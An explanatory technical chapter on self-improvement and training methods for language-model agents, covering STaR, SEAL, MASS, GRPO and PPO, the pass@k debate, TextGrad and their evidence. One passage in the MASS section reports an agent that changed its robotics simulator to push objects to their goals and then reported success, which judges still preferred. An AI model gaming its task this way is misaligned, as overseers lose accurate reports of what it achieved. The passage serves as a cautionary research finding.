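A verifier that checks only the result also accepts lucky attempts. On a five-choice question, a random guess passes a fifth of the time. Some of the reasoning that GPT-J learned to write for CommonsenseQA was circular, with GPT-J stating that the answer must have a certain property and then merely asserting that its choice had it. The loop still seems to have improved the reasoning on average. When 20 crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

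Sampling more randomly made the problem worse by producing more correct answers with incorrect working. In the addition task, the working eventually became meaningless and progress stopped. Sampling hard tasks hundreds of times carries the same risk because, as with the error-prone judge described earlier, a few accidental passes can outnumber the real successes when those are rare.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) points out that even sound successes vary in quality, but rejection sampling treats them all alike. A trace that finds the login bug in three steps counts the same as one that reads through thirty files first. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main baseline, says that such training also often damages calibration, so the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right.

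### SEAL: rewarding a model for its training data

In STaR, the model trains on its own answers. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) instead had a model write study material. Their method, SEAL, has an inner loop that trains a copy of the model on the material, and an outer loop that trains the model to write better material by rewarding it according to how much the copy learned.

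1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a *self-edit*.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the self-edit's score.
4. After scoring five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the algorithm keeps the best one per passage and trains the model to write self-edits like those.

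Step 4 uses rejection sampling again, in a 2023 version called ReST-EM. Zweiger and colleagues chose it after two standard reinforcement learning algorithms proved unstable. The model has to generate new self-edits in every round, because those that helped an earlier version of the model may be useless to the current one.

SEAL was tested with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Training on a passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy, barely above the untrained model's 32.7%. Adding self-edits that the model wrote before SEAL training gave 39.7%, and two rounds of SEAL raised this to 47.0%. Using material written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%, but with 974 questions, SEAL's 0.7-point lead could easily be chance. SEAL had a clearer lead, 43.8% to 39.4%, when the model learned 200 passages in one training run.

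Editing one sentence of the prompt raised the score about as much as training did, a gain that an optimizer changing only the weights would have missed. When the prompt asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, the model scored 49.4% without outer-loop training, higher than it scored with the default prompt after training. Two rounds of SEAL then raised the score with the rewriting prompt to 55.6%. Across the five prompts tested, training added between 2.5 and 11.4 points.

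In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose training settings and data transformations for visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The share of self-edits that led to a correct solution rose from 20% to 72.5%. But the team tested only eight puzzles, which they had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. A fixed configuration designed by people solved all eight.

SEAL also takes a lot of compute, since every reward requires training and testing a copy of the model. Each reward takes 30 to 45 seconds, and one round on 50 passages took about six hours on two high-end processors. The method needs questions and answers for every passage. When the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before, and SEAL includes nothing to prevent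 it.

Repeated rounds can also make a model's outputs more alike. Suppose an agent uses two strategies equally often, one with a 60% success rate and the other with 50%, and each round trains it to reproduce exactly the mix of strategies among its accepted attempts. The better strategy's share rises to 55% after one round and 86% after ten. By then the agent rarely tries the other strategy, even though it still works half the time and may be the only one that works on some future task.

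Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, saw this happen when they had Qwen3-8B write its own instructions for making self-edits. The similarity of the five instructions in each round rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 (1 means identical). Giving the model a record of its best and worst past instructions improved accuracy but raised similarity to 0.98. The team suggests rewarding novelty explicitly.

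They also reran SEAL's rewriting prompt, and accuracy fell from 50.3% to 40.7% over four rounds. The rewrites had become shorter, so the model may have learned to write cautiously and leave facts out. Their setup differed from SEAL's in using a different model and leaving the original passage out of the training data.

### MASS: training a better workflow into the weights

Changing the harness can give the agent better successes to train on. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) alternated between updating the harness and updating the weights, using a method called MASS. They applied it to open-ended research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. These tasks have no simple verifier, so the model judged its own work.

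First, Qwen3.6-27B searches for a good workflow for each task. A workflow is a written plan that divides the work among several copies of the model and specifies what each one reports back. The model runs a plan, compares the result with the best so far, and revises the plan. It then runs the best workflow 18 times, ranks the results by comparing them in pairs, and keeps the top 15. The team deletes the workflow from the prompts and trains the model on the traces of those 15 runs. As with the deleted hint in STaR, the model learns to do unprompted what it previously did only with help. The first cycle used 119 traces from eight tasks.

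GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained model's results with the original model's on three test tasks not used for training. The trained model won 53.9% of judgements after one cycle and 69.9% after two, where 50% would mean no improvement. The first figure is above 50% only because of the robotics task, since the model lost slightly more often than it won on the other two. The model's own judgements also agreed more often with those of the outside judges, rising from 73% to 93%, although no training example was about judging.

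Much of the improvement seems to come from delegating more often. Given only the task, the original model used a helper in 1 of 110 runs, compared with 48 after one cycle and 87 after two. When Lee and colleagues told both the original and the once-trained model to form a team, the trained model's win rate over 11 tasks was 53.5%, down from 62.4% without that instruction. So a short addition to the prompt could provide most of the first cycle's benefit. The once-trained model also hadn't fully absorbed the workflows, since it won only 17.3% of judgements against the best runs that had a workflow in the prompt.

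On public benchmarks, the average score for machine learning research papers rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 over two cycles. Missing papers score 0, and the model delivered 50 of 60 papers, up from 31. The average among delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88, so the model mostly got better at finishing papers. None of these runs used helpers, so delegation can't explain the gain. Scores on two coding benchmarks fell slightly, from 37.5% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.6% to 61.1% on SWE-bench Verified. These drops are close to the variation between runs, but they are also consistent with mild forgetting.

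One robotics run also shows how comparing finished results can reward bad work. After its robot failed to push an object and pull a lever, the agent changed the simulator to move things directly towards their goals, then reported success. Its work still beat the original model's in five of the six outside judgements. MASS never trained on that run, but its training examples come from the same kind of comparison, with a weaker model as the judge.

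## Training the weights by reinforcement learning

Training on successes alone wastes whatever the failures could teach. The reinforcement learning step described earlier uses both, pushing each rollout's probability up or down in proportion to the difference between its reward and the average. That difference is the *advantage*, and with it the policy gradient becomes

∇J = the average of (R(x, τ) − b(x)) · ∇ log p(τ | x),

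where the baseline b(x) is the average reward the current model earns on task x. (A *policy* is a model viewed as something that chooses actions.)

Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. The probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to 1, so an equal push on every rollout cancels out on average. Suppose an agent passes a task nine times in ten. Without a baseline, every success pushes with strength 1, so the update depends heavily on which successes are in the batch. With a baseline of 0.9, each success pushes up by 0.1 and the rare failure pushes down by 0.9.

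The log probability of a rollout is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the algorithm can apply the advantage to each token, again skipping those that came from tools.

### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same task

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which a team at DeepSeek published in 2024, estimates the baseline from other attempts at the same task. The agent attempts the task G times and earns rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is

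A_i = (r_i − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards).

Suppose the agent fixes the login bug in two of eight rollouts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare outcomes.

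| Successes in eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The first and last rows show groups with identical rewards, which give no gradient. At a 1% success rate, as calculated earlier, 92% of groups are like this because every attempt in them fails.

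### Limits on how far the model moves

Rollouts are slow to generate, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that produced the batch, and repeated updates could push it too far on old evidence. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, deals with this by raising a clipped objective:

L = the average over tokens of min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t), with ρ_t = p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_old(y_t | x, y_<t).

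Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it in the rollout. The current model assigns y_t probability p_θ, and the model that produced the batch assigned it p_old, so the ratio ρ_t measures how much the probability has changed. A_t is the token's advantage. The clip function keeps ρ_t between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2.

Suppose "run the tests" is a single token whose probability starts at 20% and whose advantage is +1.73. The objective rises until the probability reaches 24%, where ρ_t is 1.2, and is flat after that, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. For a token that starts at 80% with an advantage of −0.58, the contribution stops once the probability falls to 64%. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient if the probability has moved the wrong way, for instance if the second token has risen to 98%. GRPO normally uses the same clipped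 objective and gives every token in rollout i the advantage A_i. PPO gets A_t from a *value network*, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from a partial rollout.

Clipping limits the movement on each batch, but many small movements can still add up. Developers can therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J_λ = the average of R(x, τ) − λ log(p_θ(τ | x) / p_ref(τ | x)).

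Here p_ref is the probability under the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models behave identically. If a rollout is now ten times as likely as under the starting model, the logarithm is 2.3, and with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that a model trained with the penalty at λ = 0.001 solved about as many problems on one attempt as a model trained without it, but far fewer with 128 attempts. They also compared six algorithms, including GRPO, PPO and DAPO, on competition mathematics. All six raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on new problems from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. DAPO samples extra tasks to replace groups with identical rewards, and needed three to six times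 as many samples per batch.

Some signals only rank two attempts, as when both patches pass the tests and a judge prefers one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains on such pairs without first turning them into numerical rewards. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(λ [log(p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and λ again controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the difference counts, so both outputs can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The pairs also don't record how much better one attempt was, so a trivial preference counts as much as a large one.

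### Finding the step that mattered

An agent may take 40 steps before it receives a reward, and GRPO gives all 40 the same advantage. When a rollout with 39 sensible steps and one bad one fails, the update therefore makes all 40 less likely.

Suppose each of the eight login rollouts has a 50% chance of starting by opening the project's README file, which has no effect on the result. On average, one success and three failures would open it, and the pushes would cancel: 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0. But a quarter of the time, both successes will open it. If three failures do too, the net push towards opening the file is 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 1.73, half as strong as the push towards running the tests. Longer rollouts contain more of these irrelevant steps, any of which can get undeserved credit. Collecting more rollouts averages out these errors, but long rollouts also take the most time to collect.

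A value network can give more precise credit. If it predicts a 20% chance of success before the agent runs the tests and 70% after it reads the crash message, running the tests gets credit for the 50-point rise. Hebbar and colleagues used PPO this way to assign an advantage to each token of a generated program. However, the network has to predict success from unfinished work, and if almost every rollout fails, it has few examples of what leads to success.

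Another approach is to return to a point in the rollout, try different next steps and compare the final rewards. This measures the value of a step directly, but running eight continuations from each of 40 steps, averaging half a rollout each, takes as much compute as 160 full rollouts. It also works only on tasks that the agent can restart partway through.

### Training for one excellent result

Someone looking for a faster program or a tighter mathematical bound needs only one good result. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which can be the wrong target. Suppose one model scores 10 on every attempt, while another scores 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The first has the better average, 10 against 2, but the second will almost certainly produce a 20 within 100 attempts.

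Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on a single problem with an *entropic objective*, which favours the best results. Apart from a constant factor, it is

J_β = (1/β) log(the average of e^(βR)).

As *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) notes, this approaches the average reward as β falls to 0 and the maximum as β grows. With β = 0.1, the steady model in the example scores 10 and the risky one scores 4.9. With β = 1, the steady model still scores 10, but the risky one scores 17.7.

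In the update, each rollout gets a weight proportional to e^(βR), scaled so that the weights average 1, and its advantage is that weight minus 1. Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β = 1, their advantages are −0.87, −0.65, −0.05 and +1.58, compared with −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 under GRPO. Although a reward of 3 is above average, the entropic objective slightly lowers the probability of that rollout.

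No fixed β worked well throughout a run. A large β made early training unstable, while a small one made the advantages vanish later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. The team therefore adjusts β so that the rollouts' weights stay about as concentrated as if half the rollouts shared all the weight equally. A penalty also discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point.

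The full method, TTT-Discover, combines this training with a search through earlier solutions. Each step goes as follows.

1. The algorithm picks eight starting solutions from a stored collection. It favours those that scored well or led to high scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each starting solution.
3. The verifier scores all 512 attempts, and the algorithm adds them to the collection.
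4. The algorithm updates the weights once.

After 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, the method returns the best solution it has found. A run with the open model gpt-oss-120b cost about $500. The team reported every task it tried.

| Task | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover | 25,600 independent samples without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | 0.380906 |
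| First autocorrelation bound (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.50287 | 1.51004 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9591 | 0.9344 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.635983 | 2.635983 | – |
| Packing 32 circles in a square (higher) | 2.939572 | 2.939572 | – |
| TriMul program on an H100 processor, in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 1,161 | 5,390 |
| MLA-Decode program, in microseconds (lower) | 1,654 | 1,669 | 2,286 |
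| AtCoder fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 567,062 | 554,171 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher) | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 | 772,429,752 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

TTT-Discover set no record on the second autocorrelation bound or MLA-Decode, and it only matched the known circle packings, using the smaller model Qwen3-8B. Some of its other margins are small. On the Erdős problem, sampling without training also beat the earlier record. On the cell data, an evolutionary search without training scored 0.70, almost as high as TTT-Discover. The clearest success is TriMul, a calculation used in protein-structure prediction. The TriMul program was also faster than the best human entry on three other processors, although the reward measured only its speed on the H100.

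Tests on TriMul show which parts of the method mattered. The timings in these tests come from the team's own evaluator, so they differ slightly from the official ones.

| Training | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best time, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Entropic, adjusted β | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
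| Entropic, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adjusted β | Yes | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions gave the largest gain, and training helped little without reuse. With reuse, the entropic objective cut the time by another 40%, enough to beat the best human program. Each figure is the best result of one run on one task, so small differences such as 2,061 against 1,986 may be due to chance.

The method suits discovery because the goal is a solution that people can check, after which they can discard the trained model. A deployed agent has to handle tasks it hasn't seen, usually on the first attempt, so a high best score is little help to a user who gets one of the bad attempts. Even a discovered solution may need more testing before use. The organisers of the TriMul contest warned that the winning program's lower-precision arithmetic, though within the rules, could cause numerical problems in full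 workloads. The method in its current form also needs continuous rewards. If a task returns only 0 or 1 and every attempt fails, all attempts are weighted equally and the model learns nothing.

### New abilities or likelier solutions

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. If the second view is right, repeated training will stop helping once the model reliably produces the best work it was already capable of.

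Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, their starting models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In a GRPO run of 450 steps, pass@1 on new mathematics problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

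Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of these problems, so lucky guessing doesn't explain the result. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model beat its starting model at every k they tested.

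This design can show that the model could already produce a solution, but it can't show that the model lacked an ability, because 256 attempts will almost certainly miss a solution that has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution, so "new ability" only has a clear meaning relative to a number of attempts.

#### Which crossovers are real

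A crossover on a graph can also result from how the models were tested. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public models with the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and it was no longer supported after a correction for testing many models. Length limits can distort the comparison because starting models often write longer answers. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model reached the limit on 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

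Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed a crossover. DeepScaleR, for example, gained 7.6 points at k = 1 but lost 2.0 at k = 128. The other two, with 7 billion parameters, showed no statistically supported loss, so this training doesn't always cause a crossover.

The losses came from a small group of problems. DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, but it solved about 12 that the starting model never had. On the lost problems, the trained models usually finished their answers normally and often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. The effect of training can be uneven. Before training, ProRL, the other 1.5-billion-parameter model, solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, it solved one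 105 times and the other never.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its mathematical model, problems share solution strategies, and training makes the more successful strategies more likely. If different problems need different strategies, raising the average success rate must lower the success rate on some problems. The proof assumes that models solve problems this way, but its conclusion fits Yang's finding that success rates on equally hard problems can move in opposite directions.

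Other recent results are too small to settle much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a small model's pass@256 on school mathematics rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that training only made existing solutions more likely, partly because the model's internal signs of recognising planted mistakes barely changed. The high starting score supports this conclusion for most of the problems, but the rise does not, and a model could learn new ways of solving problems without getting better at recognising mistakes.

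#### A few decisions per answer

Another way to find out what training adds is to replace some of the starting model's tokens with the trained model's. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the starting model's. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised pass@1 to 13.2%.

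So the starting model could write most of a good solution, but it may not have been able to find the decisive steps alone. Four per cent of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and each one changes what follows. When the researchers used the starting model's own most likely tokens at those positions, after the same opening, pass@1 reached only 14.7%. The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so most of the gain in accuracy is possible with less loss of variety. But the mixed system has to run both models at every step, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a product.

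#### Longer training, harder tasks and agents

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025, with ProRL, that Yue and colleagues' models hadn't trained for long enough or on varied enough tasks. On Yang's competition problems, ProRL gained 11.4 points at k = 1, the most of the four models, but scored 2.1 points below its starting model at k = 128. Longer training therefore didn't prevent the loss in competition mathematics, though it may have added abilities in subjects that Yang didn't test.

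Yang also ran a controlled comparison of training methods, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four GRPO runs fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and were still 10 to 17 problems behind, out of 3,000, at 4,096 attempts. A model trained on written reference solutions stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts and was 24 problems ahead at 4,096. With one attempt (k = 1), however, one of the GRPO runs gained 23 points, against 12 for the model trained on reference solutions. The comparison is fairer than one between public models with different training histories, but the runs were short, and the reference solutions contained information that the GRPO runs did not receive.

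GRPO can't learn from a problem if every attempt fails, so changing the tasks or the rewards may help more than longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a suitable sequence of tasks can raise pass@k at large k. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which rewarding partial progress let models learn to solve problems they had always failed. It also describes studies in which models learned separate skills from examples and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, which suggests that a model can gain an ability by combining ones it already has.

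The best evidence that reinforcement learning gives agents new abilities comes from *KARL* (2026), which trained agents on knowledge tasks. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen. *KARL* treats this as evidence of new abilities, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model lacked them. If training raised the chance of success from 2% to 20% on every task, the trained model would solve 36% of tasks in two attempts and the starting model 28% in sixteen, even though the starting model could solve nearly all of them in a few hundred. Yang's tests don't settle the question for agents either, because they didn't include tasks with tools and many turns.

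## TextGrad: written criticism passed backwards through a system

Reinforcement learning needs access to a model's weights, which the companies selling many of the leading models don't provide. Outside developers can still change the prompt, but a prompt is text, so they have no numerical gradient to follow. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses written criticism instead. Starting from what was wrong with the final result, a language model works back through the system's steps and writes how each piece of text should change. Another model call then rewrites the text.

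The method imitates *backpropagation*, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network. Suppose x = 1, y = 2x, and the error to reduce is L = (y − 6)². Then y is 2 and L is 16. The derivative of L with respect to y is 2(y − 6) = −8, and each unit of x adds 2 to y, so the chain rule gives −8 × 2 = −16 for x. Subtracting a tenth of this gradient from x gives x = 2.6 and cuts the error to 0.64. In a deep network, backpropagation repeats the multiplication from the last layer to the first, giving each parameter its own gradient.

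A year earlier, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues had applied the comparison to single prompts in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023). Their algorithm, ProTeGi, tries a prompt on a batch of examples, has a model criticise the prompt based on its mistakes, and edits the prompt to address each criticism. It adds paraphrases for variety, scores all the candidates and keeps the best few for the next round. *Introducing MAPO* (2024), which builds on ProTeGi, lists its settings as 64 examples per batch, four criticisms, and six rounds with four prompts kept in each. TextGrad extended the criticism to systems with many steps, but its basic update accepts the new text without testing it, whereas ProTeGi uses scores to choose which prompts to keep.

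### One pass through a two-call system

The simplest case has one model call that answers a question and another that evaluates the answer:

Prediction = LLM(Prompt + Question)

Evaluation = LLM(Evaluation instruction + Prediction)

The plus signs join pieces of text. To improve the prompt, TextGrad makes three kinds of call.

| Step | Equation | Instruction to the model, in plain words |
|---|---|---|
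| Criticise the answer | ∂Evaluation/∂Prediction = ∇_LLM(Prediction, Evaluation) | Here are an answer and its evaluation. Explain how the answer should change to earn a better one. |
| Criticise the prompt | ∂Evaluation/∂Prompt = ∇_LLM(Prompt, Prediction, ∂Evaluation/∂Prediction) | Here are a prompt, the answer it produced and criticism of that answer. Explain how the prompt should change. |
| Rewrite the prompt | Prompt_new = TGD.step(Prompt, ∂Evaluation/∂Prompt) | Here are a prompt and criticism of it. Write a new version that deals with the criticism. |

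The fractions look like derivatives but stand for text. ∂Evaluation/∂Prompt is the criticism of the prompt, and ∇_LLM, the *backward operator*, is the model call that writes it. TGD stands for textual gradient descent.

In one *TextGrad* example, the question lists three yams and one each of six other vegetables, and asks how many vegetables there are. The prompt says to think step by step. The model lists seven kinds of vegetable and answers 7, though the three yams bring the total to 9. The criticism of the answer could be that it counted the three yams as one. The published criticism of the prompt is that it should require the model to state every quantity and the sum, and verify each intermediate step. The update call then writes these requirements into the prompt.

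The backward operator's instructions tell it not to write the new version itself and not to give feedback on text that already works well. The update call's prompt also warns that the feedback may be noisy, and it sometimes is. In another published example, the model correctly counts eight animals, but the critic recommends a shorter answer to speed up the program that checks whether the answer is correct.

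With three questions per batch, one round takes 13 calls: six forward (three answers and three evaluations), six backward and one update. Testing three candidate prompts on 50 validation questions adds at least 150 calls, or 300 if a model marks the answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 12 rounds of three questions on object counting. Ordinary code marked the answers, so the rounds took at most 120 calls. Checking the new prompt on 100 validation questions after every round took another 1,200 calls, although these went to the cheaper of the two models.

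### Systems with many steps

A larger system forms a *computation graph*. Each node is a *variable*, usually a piece of text, and an edge runs from one variable to another if the first helped to produce the second. Each variable v is the output of some function of the variables before it:

v = f_v(PredecessorsOf(v)).

The function can be a model call, a search engine or a simulator. After a run, TextGrad goes through the graph in reverse and collects criticism of v from every variable w that used it:

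∂L/∂v = ⋃ ∇_f(v, w, ∂L/∂w), over all w in SuccessorsOf(v).

L is the final evaluation, and the union sign means the criticisms go into one collection. Suppose an agent fixing the login bug writes a bug report. One call uses the report to write the patch, and another uses it to write new tests. If the patch crashes on a missing password and the tests expect the wrong error message, the bug report receives two criticisms, one through the patch and one through the tests. A graph with n edges needs at most n backward calls. Batches work the same way, with the criticisms from different questions placed one after another.

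The faulty variable can be something other than a prompt, such as a retrieved document. *TRACE* (2026) applies the idea to records of agent conversations. In its example, a support agent retrieves an outdated document and tells a customer that refunds are available for 14 days instead of 30. The backward pass assigns most of the blame to the document, and the criticism specifies the correction.

Users can steer the rewriting through the short description of each variable's role. For example, describing an answer as "the final numerical answer" leads the update call to remove the reasoning. Users can also include earlier versions of the text in the update call, or add constraints, such as a fixed format for the last line. Constraints can protect requirements that the score doesn't measure, but models follow them less reliably as more are added.

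### Improving one answer or a reusable prompt

The variable can also be the answer itself. Rewriting one answer several times is test-time scaling, whereas rewriting a prompt used for many tasks improves the harness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried both with 2024 models.

| Task | Text rewritten | Model doing the task | Before | TextGrad | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Answer | gpt-4o | 51.0% | 55.0% | – |
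| LeetCode Hard, programming | Answer | gpt-4o | 23% | 36% | 31% (Reflexion) |
| Object counting | Prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo | 77.8% | 91.9% | 84.9% (DSPy) |
| Word sorting | Prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% (DSPy) |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% (DSPy) |

TextGrad's gain on GPQA was eight of 198 questions. It rewrote each answer three times, using three calls per rewrite, and took a majority vote over all the versions, whereas the baseline answered once. Some of the gain may therefore come from voting. On LeetCode Hard, the critic received results from a few simple tests, and hidden tests on the LeetCode website determined the score. TextGrad and Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model reflects on failed tests before trying again, each had five rounds. TextGrad solved about two more of the 39 problems than Reflexion, averaged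 over five runs.

In the prompt experiments, gpt-4o, the stronger model, wrote the criticism and gpt-3.5-turbo answered the questions. The final prompt for object counting contained instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the total. DSPy, a framework for building and tuning systems of model calls, instead put up to eight worked examples in the prompt. It matched TextGrad on two of the three tasks. Combining DSPy's examples with TextGrad's instructions raised the GSM8K score only to 82.1%.

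The same code also redesigned molecules and adjusted settings for radiotherapy plans, using scores from simulators. Those results show how widely the method applies, but nobody had tested the molecules in a laboratory or the plans on patients.

### Where the comparison with gradients fails

Ordinary gradient descent has a step size. In the numerical example, moving x by half the gradient instead of a tenth would take it to 9 and raise the error from 16 to 144. For a smooth function, a small enough step always reduces the error unless the gradient is zero. TextGrad has no equivalent of a small enough step, because an update call that receives one minor criticism can still rewrite the whole prompt. Nothing guarantees that the new prompt will be better, even on the questions that produced the criticism.

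TextGrad also has no true chain rule. The product −8 × 2 is exact, whereas criticism of a prompt is a model's guess about which instruction would have led to a better answer. If the criticism of the answer is wrong, the next call builds on the mistake. Numerical gradients of +3 and −3 cancel when added, but conflicting criticisms such as "be brief" and "show every step" both go into the same list, and the update call has to reconcile them.

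*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text optimization behaves as the gradient analogy predicts. The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets: GPQA Diamond, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, which asks which characters in a puzzle are telling the truth. Each training run made ten updates from batches of three questions. The team ran 30 trials of each setting in which the new prompt always replaced the old one, but only five of each setting that used validation. In the validated settings, each update produced three candidate prompts, and the best one replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions.

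They first compared the full backward procedure with a single call that read the marked answers and wrote a new prompt directly. The full procedure did significantly better only on Web of Lies, and only without validation. On the arithmetic problems, the single call scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Criticising the answer and the prompt in separate calls therefore brought little consistent benefit.

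Then they replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones. Training a network's weights on such data would normally ruin it, but here the team found no significant harm on any dataset. Removing the answers did hurt, again only on Web of Lies without validation. A likely reason is that the model answered "unknown" too often on these puzzles, and the critic had less reason to flag this as a mistake without a label than with a random wrong one, which usually differed from "unknown".

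The number of trials limits what can be concluded from these results. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), the main comparisons had a power of 0.79 in the unvalidated settings but only 0.12 in the validated ones. The unvalidated trials would probably have revealed serious harm from wrong labels, but could have missed moderate harm. The validated trials would have missed even a large effect 88% of the time, so their null results are very little evidence that there was no effect. More trials would have been expensive, since the experiments already used about $42,500 worth of tokens.

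#### What the updates teach

Melcer and colleagues think the updates mostly teach general habits, such as reasoning step by step, avoiding "unknown" and keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. The model's answers are often enough to show that these habits are needed, even when the labels are wrong. The updates rarely add anything specific to one question. Longer training supports this explanation. After 100 updates on the same 30 questions, accuracy on them was no better than after the first ten, and prompts trained on wrong labels didn't lead the model to reproduce those labels.

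A model can pick up such habits without any examples. When the team only told it to improve the prompt, scores rose significantly on GPQA and the arithmetic problems, though not on Web of Lies. Feedback from examples raised the arithmetic score further, but anyone measuring the value of feedback should compare it with this simpler method as well as with the original prompt.

One successful prompt came from misleading criticism. In some Web of Lies trials, a second model marked the answers without seeing the correct ones. It labelled three characters as truthful, although the status of one could not be determined. The next criticism extended this error into a false general claim that the puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely. This raised the score because "unknown" was rarely correct, but it would also make the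 model more likely to invent an answer when none exists.

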